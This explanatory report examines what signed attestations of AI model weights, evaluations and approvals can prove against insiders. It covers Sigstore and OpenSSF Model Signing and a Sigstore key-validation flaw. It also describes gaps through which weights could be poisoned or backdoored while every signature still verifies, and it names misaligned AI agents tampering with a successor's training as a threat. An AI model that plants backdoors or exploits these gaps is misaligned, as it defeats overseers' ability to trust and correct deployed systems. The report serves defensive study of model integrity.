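# What Cryptographic Attestations of Model Safety Can and Cannot Prove About Insider Action

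## What are signed attestations, and who is an insider?

A cryptographic attestation is a signed statement about a named digital object, such as a file, a test run or a software release. A company that develops AI models can sign statements that a certain file holds a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), that those weights reached a certain score on a safety evaluation, or that certain people approved the release. A customer or regulator can check the signatures without relying on whoever passed the file along. Software companies have long used this technique to protect programs from tampering on their way to the user. It is harder to protect against an insider, someone who works for the developer or holds its credentials, and who may use the signing system as part of the job.

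### Digests, keys and certificates

Signing starts with a digest, a short number of fixed length that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can, in practice, find two different files with the same digest. One line in a record can therefore identify a file of several terabytes.

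The signer also needs a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps the signing key secret, but anyone may have the public key. Signing software combines the signing key with the digest of a message to produce a signature. Checking software takes the message, the signature and the public key and returns yes or no. A yes means that someone who could use the signing key signed exactly this message.

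A public key does not identify its owner, so a certificate authority, an organisation that the checker already trusts, signs a statement that the key belongs to a given person, company or automated job. This signed statement is called a certificate.

If the signing key is stored in a file on a server, anyone who can read the file can copy it and go on signing elsewhere for years. A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that keeps the key inside and signs on request, which makes the key very hard to copy. The HSM doesn't determine who may send requests, so organisations control that with accounts, permissions and rules. Key custody covers both where the key is kept and who can use it.

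Sigstore, an open-source project, lets people sign without storing keys. This is called keyless signing, although a key does exist for a few minutes. According to Sigstore's *Overview*, the signer's program creates a new key pair, and the signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. The provider issues an identity token, a short-lived credential that proves control of the account. (An automated job can get its own token.) The program sends the token and the new public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, with a signature proving that it holds the matching signing key. Fulcio checks that the token came from the provider and then, according to Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*, issues a certificate that binds the public key to the email address or the job. The certificate lasts ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. The program signs, discards the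 signing key, and enters the digest, signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that anyone can check for omissions and changes.

This removes the key that a thief might find on a disk, but it makes the login account a more valuable target. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity, so anyone who briefly controls an employee's account can sign as that employee. Fulcio also has its own long-lived key, which its operator may keep in an HSM, a cloud key service or just a password-protected file.

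### What an attestation contains

A signature on a bare file could mean that the signer made the file, tested it, or thinks it fit for customers, so signer and checker have to agree beforehand on which. An attestation puts the meaning in writing. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to user, and its *Software attestations* describes the usual layers. A statement consists of a subject and a claim about it, called the predicate. An envelope around the statement carries the signature, which "only denotes who created the attestation" and doesn't show whether the claim is true.

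The in-toto project's *Statement layer specification* defines a common format for the statement. Each subject must have a digest and may have a name, but software matches subjects purely by digest, so renaming a file makes no difference. The format has no field for the time. A signer can write a date into the claim, but that date is only as reliable as the signer. An outside service such as a transparency log can also add a timestamp. To read an attestation, a reader needs to find its subject, claim, signer and time, and ask where each came from.

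A fictional developer, the example lab, is about to release a model. A cloud company will host the weights and wants evidence that it is serving the model the lab tested. The lab signs three records, shown here with shortened digests.

```
W  (weights)
   subject   digest of the weight files: 7c1e...
   claim     these are the final weights of the model, version 1.0
   signer    the lab's release key, in an HSM
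   time      2 March 2026

E  (evaluation)
   subject   digest of the weight files: 7c1e...
   claim     on the test suite with digest b4d0..., the model refused
             988 of 1,000 harmful requests (pass mark: 980)
   signer    the evaluation team's account, by keyless signing
   time      9 March 2026

D  (deployment approval)
   subject   digest of W: 19fa...   digest of E: e203...
   claim     the lab may serve these weights with the serving
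             configuration 5d77... until 9 September 2026;
             approvers: head of safety, release manager
   signer    the release manager's key, in an HSM
   time      12 March 2026
```

The serving configuration in D consists of the filters, tools, and system prompt that the model runs with. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the model receives before any user's message. D names two approvers but is signed with only one key. A stricter lab could use threshold approval, requiring both approvers to sign.

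The cloud company needs a verifier policy, the rules its software uses to decide what to accept. A sensible policy would check that each signature comes from the expected signer. It would also compare the digest of the weights that arrived with W and E, and the digests of W and E with D. It would refuse the model if the score is too low or the approval has expired. The digest comparisons detect weights replaced in transit or a good score attached to a different model, but they can't detect training data that was poisoned before the lab computed its first digest.

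Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a longer chain of the same type, running from the training data through the weights and the deployment to every answer, with each record holding the hash of the one before. The proposal is one person's draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and it expired in October 2026 without becoming a standard. Sharif concedes that an attacker who compromises the provider's root key can forge the entire chain, and relies on a hardware security module (HSM) and a key ceremony with several participants to prevent this.

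### Secret changes and stolen secrets

Signatures concern the integrity of AI systems, whereas most discussion of security at AI companies concerns theft of the weights. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) start from the usual division of information security into confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data and systems uncorrupted) and availability (keeping systems running). They say an AI system has integrity if it is free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. They argue that companies and governments have given integrity too little attention, while market incentives take care of availability, because outages cost money, and confidentiality at least has a published framework of threats and defences.

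A recent criminal case shows the difference between attacks on confidentiality and attacks on integrity. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Officials called it an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Former employees had complained for years that anyone with access to the company's code could look into many projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI responded that its main code repository does not contain the model weights. If the charge is true, hiding the recorder was an insider attack on confidentiality. It would not have changed any model,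 so every signature on OpenAI's models would still have verified. An engineer who alters a model attacks its integrity, and can do so without taking any information out of the company.

Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from a general political slant, which is fairly easy to find by asking the model political questions, to a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions. "Secret loyalties" go further, with the model pursuing the attacker's interests on its own initiative, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) mainly against model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it.

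Definitions of integrity differ on whether they cover changes ordered by an organisation's own leaders. Under SLSA, source code has integrity if it represents the producer's intent and has passed through all the expected steps unmodified. A backdoor ordered by the head of the company would meet the intent condition. SLSA's stated scope excludes organisations that produce malicious software on purpose, and is limited to reducing insider risk within an organisation that the user already trusts. Banerjee and Aarne's wider phrase, "secret or unauthorised", also covers a change that the chief executive authorised but kept from everyone else.

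The paper names four kinds of attacker. It considers nation-states the most likely to try, held back mostly by the diplomatic consequences of getting caught. It rates insiders as moderately likely to try, with prosecution as the deterrent. It gives terrorist organisations the same rating but considers them less likely to succeed, since their limited skills would mostly confine them to planting bad text in public data. The fourth is a misaligned AI agent, a system with goals its developers did not intend, which might tamper with the training of its successor. The paper leaves out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or from stealing the weights.

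That list sorts attackers by who they are, but for signatures their access matters more, and different kinds of attackers can have the same access. A foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee or steal a login, and an AI agent works through credentials that the lab issued. Most of the data for the last stages of training is private, and Banerjee and Aarne think that poisoning it generally requires insider access.

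### Who counts as an insider

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including contractors, vendors and former staff. A lab that signs with accounts and keys should also count an outsider with a stolen employee account, because the signing system can check only the account. It should count AI agents too. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most official definitions refer to "a person", and argues that a model with authorised access and the ability to act against its organisation's wishes poses a risk functionally indistinguishable from a human insider's. The memorandum concerns government agencies and grants that bad behaviour in controlled tests need not carry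 over to real use, but its argument about access also applies to AI developers whose agents write training code or run evaluations.

What insiders could do to the example lab's records depends first on what they hold.

| Insider | What they hold | Where they touch the records |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Write access to training data or code | Shapes the weights before W exists |
| Evaluator | The test suite, the test machines, the evaluation account | Produces the score in E |
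| Release manager | The power to assemble and send out a release | Picks the serving configuration and signs D |
| Key custodian | The signing keys, or the HSM that holds them | Can obtain signatures for W and D |
| Administrator of the signing system | The accounts, permissions and software around the keys | Sets who may request a signature |
| Executive | Authority over everyone above | Can order, hurry or waive any step |
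| Outsider with a stolen employee account | Whatever that employee holds | Acts and signs as that employee |
| AI agent with credentials | Whatever access the lab gave it | Depends on the task: code, tests or release |

What an insider can do does not depend simply on rank. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need and may influence the reviews meant to check them. Junior researchers work directly on the training pipeline, data and weights, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's.

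Insiders' motives vary as much as their access, and it helps to distinguish four kinds. The most familiar is malice. SLSA's list of real attacks includes one by a contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, who used access to the code to redirect money to themselves. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a press report of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code, though few details are public.

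CISA's typology has no separate entry for coercion and files recruitment by outsiders under collusion. Coercion deserves its own entry because an employee acting under threat may have no grievance or greed for a colleague to notice. An attacker can also use an honest employee by deceiving them, as when an evaluator runs a doctored test suite or an approver signs after reading a false summary. CISA has since revised its guide for insider-threat programmes, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive.

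Shortcut-taking may be the most ordinary of the four. In February 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder said publicly that an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). Three months later Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification by an employee and admitted that someone had circumvented its code review, but gave no motive in its explanation (Newsday, 2025). According to xAI, both changes were to Grok's instructions, which a record like W does not cover, so the example lab includes a digest of its serving configuration in D.

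A signature doesn't record the signer's motive. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management company SailPoint, similarly says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when someone or something acts with legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. This is even harder for the cloud company checking W, E and D, because it has only the records and the weights to go on. Which of these people could act while every signature still verifies?

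## What does a valid signature prove?

Any of them who can get the lab's systems to sign a false record could, because cryptographers count a signature as forged only if the signer never signed that message. Their standard definition of security, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest developed in the 1980s, is existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack. It describes a game between an attacker and a signer:

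1. The signer generates a key pair, publishes the public key and keeps the signing key secret.
2. The attacker chooses a message and the signer signs it. The attacker studies the signature, chooses another message, and repeats this as often as time allows.
3. The attacker produces a message and a signature.
4. The attacker wins if the signature verifies under the public key and the signer never signed that message in step 2.

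A signature scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning. "Existential" means that the attacker wins by forging a signature on any new message, even gibberish. "Chosen-message" means that the attacker can choose messages for the signer to sign during the attack. Even an attacker who has obtained signatures on thousands of chosen records therefore has a negligible chance of forging a signature on a new one.

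Step 2 also gives the attacker roughly the same access to the signing system that the example lab gives its own staff. If an evaluator has the system sign a record E with an invented score, that record counts as one of the signer's messages, so the definition treats the signature as genuine.

Proofs that a signature scheme is unforgeable assume that the signer generated the key pair honestly, that nobody can find two messages with the same digest, and that nobody can compute the signing key from the public key. Each of these assumptions has failed in practice or come into doubt.

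### From the bytes to the truth

The cloud company that checks record E wants to conclude that the model refused 988 of 1,000 harmful requests. It has to make five inferences to get from the signature to that conclusion.

| Inference | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Someone signed exactly these bytes | A sound signature scheme and hash function, and correct checking software |
| They used this key | The same |
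| The key's owner did it | A truthful certificate, and key custody that kept everyone else out |
| The owner acted knowingly and freely | A faithful display of what the owner was signing, and no deception or threats |
| The claim is true | Evidence about the model, such as a second run of the test |

Mathematically, a valid signature proves only that particular bytes were signed with a particular key. Linking that key to its owner requires facts about people and organisations. Sigstore lists the questions that traditional signing leaves open: who the signer is, how they keep the key safe, and how, after a compromise, they can convince users that a replacement key isn't the attacker's. The certificate for E shows only that somebody controlled the evaluation team's account. If four people share that account, the certificate doesn't show which of them signed.

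It is harder to establish that the signer knew what they were signing, partly because people can't read digests. Record D refers to W and E by their digests, and the release manager relies on software to fetch the corresponding records. An insider who controls that software could display one evaluation and submit the digest of another for signing. If an automated job signs the record, nobody may have looked at it.

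Signatures don't show duress either. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, always produces the same 64-byte signature from the same key and message. A signature made under threat is therefore identical to one made willingly.

What makes a claim true depends on the kind of claim. The cloud company could test E by running the same test suite on the same weights. D is a claim of approval, which authorised people make true by approving, so its truth depends largely on whether the right people approved and whether they knew what they were approving.

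### The Sigstore flaw

On 3 December 2026 the software-security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw in Sigstore that undermined even the inference about the bytes. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that an attacker with a single stolen identity token could keep producing valid signatures indefinitely.

The flaw concerned Ed25519, which Bernstein and colleagues proposed in 2012, according to *Double Public Key Signing Function Oracle Attack on EdDSA Software Implementations* (2023). Ed25519 works with points on an elliptic curve. These points can be added together, and [n]P means the sum of n copies of the point P. One point, the identity, behaves like zero. Adding it to another point leaves that point unchanged, and multiplying it by any number gives the identity again.

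The signer has a secret number a. The public key is the point A = [a]B, where B is a fixed point that everyone uses. To sign a message M, the software derives a second secret number r and computes:

```
R = [r]B
k = hash of (R, A, M)
S = r + k·a      (modulo the order of B)
```

The signature consists of R and S. The checker recomputes k from the message and tests whether

```
[S]B = R + [k]A
```

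For an honest signature, both sides equal [r + k·a]B. The message M affects the test only through k. If someone alters M, k changes, so the right-hand side becomes a different point, and finding an S that matches it requires the secret number a.

Suppose A is the identity point. Then [k]A is also the identity for every k, and the test reduces to [S]B = R, which doesn't depend on the message. Anyone can find values of R and S that satisfy this equation without knowing a secret, and the same pair passes for every message. Sigstore accepted the identity point as a valid public key.

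This doesn't contradict the security proofs for Ed25519, which assume that an honest signer generates the key pair. In Sigstore, the person requesting the certificate supplies the public key. A separate property called message binding covers this case. It requires that no public key, even one chosen maliciously, should allow one signature to be valid for two different messages.

An attacker still needed an identity token to get a certificate in the victim's name, but the fixed signature also passed Fulcio's check that the applicant holds the matching signing key. The certificate expired after ten minutes, which should have prevented further misuse.

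Timestamps made the attacker's signature usable after its ten-minute certificate had expired. People check software long after that, so Sigstore has them check that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. The evidence can be an entry in the transparency log or a timestamp from an outside service, which signs a digest together with the time. Sigstore has the service timestamp the signature rather than the file. Normally that is enough, because a signature is valid for only one file, but the attacker's was valid for every file, so one timestamp from the ten-minute window would work even for files that didn't yet exist.

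At the example lab, an evaluator could have obtained such a certificate and timestamp in March, left the company, and signed a new version of E in October, even if the lab had closed their account. A checker that relied on the timestamp would have dated the signature to March.

Chainguard points out that neither the unusual key nor the timestamp design was broken on its own, so tools that test one code repository at a time miss the combination. Chainguard's testing system, which uses frontier AI models to probe running software, found the flaw, and the company reported it on 22 November. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day. The public advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, followed on 3 December.

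The general remedy is to refuse such keys. RustSec, which publishes security advisories for the Rust programming language, describes the same mistake in the library dcrypt-sign. Version 2.0.0 rejects the identity and other small-order points, which return to the identity after a few additions. RustSec also advises users to audit the keys they have already registered and to review past actions that relied on keys from outside. Anyone can do a similar check on old Sigstore attestations by searching for the identity point, because each certificate displays its public key. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-26007* describes another missing check on public keys, in a Python cryptography library whose functions failed to check whether a key belonged to the right group of points.

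### Flame and the broken hash function

If two messages have the same digest, a signature on one is also valid for the other. The best-known program to exploit this is Flame, an espionage program that security researchers found in 2012. Flame could pass as a Windows update because it carried a certificate that had a valid Microsoft signature, even though Microsoft had never issued it.

A Microsoft licensing service still used MD5, an old hash function, when signing certificates for business customers. The attackers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest, had the service sign the harmless one and moved the signature to the other. They didn't need to steal Microsoft's key or recruit an employee. This clearly wins the game, since they turned a signature on one message into a valid signature on another.

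Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published MD5 collisions (pairs of messages with the same digest) in 2004, and in 2008 another team used the weakness to make a false certificate authority. Microsoft withdrew trust from the affected authorities only in June 2012, after the discovery of Flame. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens analysed Flame's forged certificate and found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the collision attack.

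This kind of attack favours insiders because the attacker has to prepare both messages. An outsider who has only a finished file cannot use it. An engineer who assembles the weights before anyone signs them is much better placed, with billions of numbers to adjust. Nobody has published a collision for SHA-256, the function behind the example lab's digests, but a lab that kept an old hash function for convenience would expose itself to this attack, primarily from its own staff.

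### The findings of December 2026

The assumption that nobody can compute a signing key from its public key came into doubt in December 2026. On 2 December, three US agencies announced in a joint statement on the National Security Agency (NSA) website that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several algorithms, some of them widely used to sign software. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't describe those algorithms as broken and that none of them had been approved for such networks.

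Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms that the US standards institute NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. However, they are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

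According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, a very common 256-bit elliptic curve, from 15 March 2027. Google hasn't explained why. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimates that about 23% of unexpired web certificates depend on such a key, most of them from Google's own certificate authority. The rule applies to website certificates from public authorities. It exempts an organisation's private authority and doesn't affect signed files, so it won't make any model attestation fail.

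Everything more specific is inference or rumour. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, inferred from the NSA's list that 256-bit curves, including the one behind Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his reasoning that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since nobody had announced a leap in quantum hardware. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from an unnamed source that P-256 was broken, but he cautioned that cryptographers call any scheme "broken" if it falls short of its design strength.

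The cryptographer Adam Back was unconvinced. He objected that the NSA's approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015, so its absence from new guidance is not news (Martin, 2026, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*). Hurst had also read the list cautiously, but he changed his mind when Google proved willing to impose such a burden on its own certificate authority. On 7 December, *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) relayed a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the flaw does concern elliptic curves.

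The evidence points towards 256-bit curves, but the companies have confirmed only that weaknesses exist. How much those weaknesses speed up an attack matters most. The best published attack on a sound 256-bit curve takes around 2^128 steps, far more than any computer can perform. An attack that took 2^100 steps would alarm cryptographers but still be too slow to forge a signature, whereas a well-funded attacker could carry out one that took 2^60.

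If such an attack became practical, key custody would no longer protect the signer, because an attacker could compute the signing key from the public key without access to the HSM. A guilty insider would also benefit. Today, a release manager whose key signed a bad approval has to explain how that happened, but with a weak curve, the manager could plausibly blame an outsider.

### Default algorithms and old records

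A lab that keeps its signing tools' default settings will probably depend on P-256. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) explains that Sigstore deliberately fixed P-256 with SHA-256 for most steps. Trail of Bits has since helped make the algorithms configurable and written code for ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum signature standards.

Sigstore's specification for its public service requires the P-384 curve for Fulcio's certificate chain but uses the smaller P-256 for the keys of TUF, the system that gives verification software its list of trusted authorities. If an attacker can forge that list, the larger curve in the certificate chain offers little protection.

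Signing tools for models follow the same pattern. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore as the default for every machine-learning pipeline, and the simplest command in the project's software package, *model-signing 1.1.1*, signs through Sigstore. Developers who manage their own keys may end up with the same curve, because the example in older instructions, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, generates a P-256 key.

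Some other projects changed course within days of the agencies' announcement. OpenSSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers, now generates P-384 keys by default in its development version, according to rueda (2026), in *Cryptography changes in OpenSSH (in OpenBSD -current)*. For signatures, it most prefers a hybrid of ML-DSA and Ed25519, so a forger would have to break both. Denis (2026), in *Minisign 2 is here*, explains that file-signing tools can't simply swap algorithms because most post-quantum schemes are slow or have large keys or signatures. Denis adds that nobody has shown a practical attack on Ed25519 when it is implemented and used correctly.

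New signature algorithms protect only the records signed with them. Suppose a regulator opens record E in 2031, when anyone can compute a P-256 signing key from its public key. The signature still verifies, but the regulator can't tell whether the evaluation team made it in 2026 or a forger made it last week. Sigstore's program discarded the signing key within minutes, but a forger could recompute it from the public key in the certificate.

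The lab could sign its old records again with an ML-DSA key. That would show which records the lab endorsed on the day it re-signed them, but an insider who controls the archive could alter a record just before then. A timestamp from an independent service is better evidence because it shows that the exact record existed by a certain date. The timestamp should cover the whole record and its certificate, not just the signature, as the Sigstore flaw showed. The service also needs to sign with an algorithm that will still be secure in 2031.

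The timestamp has to come before the old algorithm fails, because a later one may only record the date of a forgery. Likewise, if SHA-256 ever weakens, the lab will have to compute new digests from the original files while the old digests can still be trusted. It can do that for W only if it has kept several terabytes of weights.

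## What does a signature on model weights establish?

The example lab's record W identifies the weights by a single digest, but a large model is usually a folder of many files. Most hold weights, and others hold settings, the tokenizer (which converts text into the numbered pieces that the model processes) and the chat template (which marks where each speaker's turn begins). In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format for signing such a folder as one unit.

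### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works as follows:

1. The signing software computes a digest of every file. It can split very large files into pieces and hash several pieces at once.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest. It can also hash the manifest's digests into one root digest, such as the 7c1e... in record W.
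3. It signs the manifest, either with a stored key or by keyless signing.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the certificate in a separate file, called a bundle. The model's own files don't change.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a group of AI and security companies, recommends this format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) warns that files with separate signatures can stop matching one another, and that users would have to fetch and check each one. With a single manifest, the whole check fails if any file has changed.

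A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes. Hashing it in one stream at 2 gigabytes per second takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Sixteen streams would take about a minute, provided the storage could deliver 32 gigabytes per second.

Hashing speeds vary widely in practice. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion parameters. If each parameter took four bytes, that is about a quarter of a gigabyte per second, and at that rate the 2-terabyte model would take more than two hours. The paper's own system hashes on the graphics chips that run the model, and was up to 269 times faster than the paper's baseline.

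Hashing the files as they arrive adds even less time. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) timed downloads of 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53%. If an operator skips the check because it is slow, the delay probably comes from hashing after the download instead of during it.

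### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that signing happens just before publication. Its example of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows which files NVIDIA published, but it can't show what happened at Meta during training.

IBM signs models in its Granite family and describes the feature as experimental. Google and its model-sharing site Kaggle have built a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF. This spares authors any extra work. However, an insider who changes the files before uploading them still gets a signature.

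There appears to be no 2026 count of how many published models are signed or how many users verify the signatures. Kliukovkin judged in July 2026 that publishers had begun signing models, but that checking signatures when a model is deployed was still manual. Kliukovkin had proposed automatic checks for KServe, a widely used model-serving system, and the proposal was still under review.

Older figures suggest that adoption of signing started low. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only two verified organisations on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, had any repositories with signed changes. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with three registries for other software and found that mandatory signing increased the number of signatures, while dedicated tools improved their quality. If the same holds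 for OMS, its adoption will depend more on hosting sites' rules than on the format.

### When a successful check means little

A signature is useful only if the user knows whose signature to expect. Anyone can alter a model and sign the result under their own name, and the signature will be cryptographically valid. The OMS software makes the user configure verification because, according to Sigstore's documentation, there are no sensible defaults. IBM's instructions specify both the email address that should appear in the certificate and the login service that should have verified it. A company that wraps the tool in its own script and accepts any valid certificate loses this protection.

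A signature check also depends on where the user gets the expected signer's key or certificate. NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from the same NGC service that supplies the model and the signature. Someone who controlled that service could in principle replace all three. A user who had obtained the certificate earlier, or through another channel, would notice the replacement.

A valid signature from the right signer may still be on the wrong model. Kliukovkin points out that a policy that checks only the signer accepts anything that signer ever signed, including old versions and different models. Suppose the example lab used its release key to sign a checkpoint from before safety training. An insider could substitute that checkpoint for version 1.0, and the signature would verify. The cloud company would catch the substitution by comparing the checkpoint's digest with record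 D, but a customer who checked only the signature would not.

The check may not cover every file. By default, the OMS software skips files belonging to the version-control system git, and signers can exclude other paths. This option is meant for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the signer won't distribute, according to Sigstore's documentation. Sigstore's *Releases* reports that version 1.1.0 records the excluded paths in the signature and can skip them automatically during verification. An insider who prepares the signature could therefore exclude a file that does matter, and the user's software might skip it too, though the user can find the exclusion by reading the recorded paths.

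The same version added an option to accept files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient when users keep notes or logs beside a model, but it is risky because software that loads models often looks for files by their usual names and may load one that nobody signed.

The checking program can fail too. Version 1.0.1 fixed a bug in the command-line tool that made it report success and exit with a success code even when signature verification failed. An automated pipeline that relied on that code would have accepted a forged model. A lab can catch such errors by regularly running its checker on a model with a bad signature and confirming that the checker rejects it.

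A missing signature should also stop the model from loading. Kliukovkin notes that an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature, so a system that only warns about missing signatures doesn't protect integrity. In Kliukovkin's design, the software verifies the files once, at start-up, so an operator with access to the running system could alter them afterwards. CoSAI recommends checking again just before the model goes from disk into memory, which leaves less time for such changes.

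### What can change while W still verifies

If the cloud company avoids all these mistakes and W verifies, the company has the weight files that the lab signed, but the model's behaviour also depends on the rest of the system.

| Part of the system | How it affects behaviour | What would reveal a change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The digest of the serving configuration in D |
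| Tokenizer and chat template | Determine what the model receives when a user types | Listing both files in the signed manifest |
| Adapter weights | Modify the model's calculations with a small set of extra numbers | Listing approved adapters and refusing others |
| Quantised copy | Replaces the weights with rounded ones | Recomputing the copy from the signed weights |
| Inference code | Runs the calculations and selects each word of the answer | A digest of the serving software |

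The tokenizer and chat template are easy to overlook, and neither of the example lab's records includes them. W lists only weight files, and D covers the filters, tools and system prompt. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through this sort of gap. It describes a common practice of signing the weights or the packaged program and treating templates as code that anyone may edit later. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would block that attack, but model-sharing sites rarely do this. The lab can easily close its own gap by using OMS to list the tokenizer and template files alongside the weights. Record D concerns a separate question, whether the cloud company runs what the lab approved.

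Quantisation is harder to handle. It rounds each weight to fewer bits, for example from 16 to about 4, so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. This may change every byte of the weight files, so W's digest no longer matches. The person who makes the quantised copy can sign it, but the signature proves only who made the copy. Someone who inserted a backdoor while rounding the weights could also validly sign the result.

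Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could instead repeat the rounding and compare digests. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, 198 contained weight files. None of these recorded the software build in enough detail to meet their standard for an exact repetition.

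Liu and Tsai did reproduce some copies, though. They tried eight files from four models whose publisher had disclosed the main ingredients. Using only the disclosed information, they reproduced one file. They then supplied two missing details: how precisely to store each part of the model, and whether the compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one step. With these, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on a common type of processor.

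The compiler setting matters because merging the two operations changes how the computer rounds the result, so two honest people can produce different files. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could hide small changes to about 0.2% of the weights within this variation, and more if the checker has to allow for more kinds of computer. Turning the merging off removed the variation on the systems where they tested this, with almost no loss of quality. The example lab could therefore publish its exact settings, or make the quantised copies itself and test and sign each one.

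Repeating the rounding doesn't protect against the people who made the original weights. An engineer could design weights that behave well at full precision but badly after correct rounding. The lab would need to run its safety evaluation on the quantised copy to have a chance of catching this.

### Poison before the signature

An engineer who corrupts the training doesn't need to tamper with any signed file. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples. If some of those examples teach a backdoor, the finished weights contain it, and the signing software hashes them like any others. W's claim that "these are the final weights of the model, version 1.0" is still true.

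When Google (2025) introduced model signing, it promised that users could trust a signed model on the condition that the training infrastructure was trustworthy and uncompromised. CoSAI likewise acknowledges that a signature can't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Gan and Ghodsi are less careful when they blame a lack of authentication for an intern's alleged sabotage of models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. If the intern altered the training code, a signature on the finished model would still have verified.

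Poisoning a model may take only a small amount of data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

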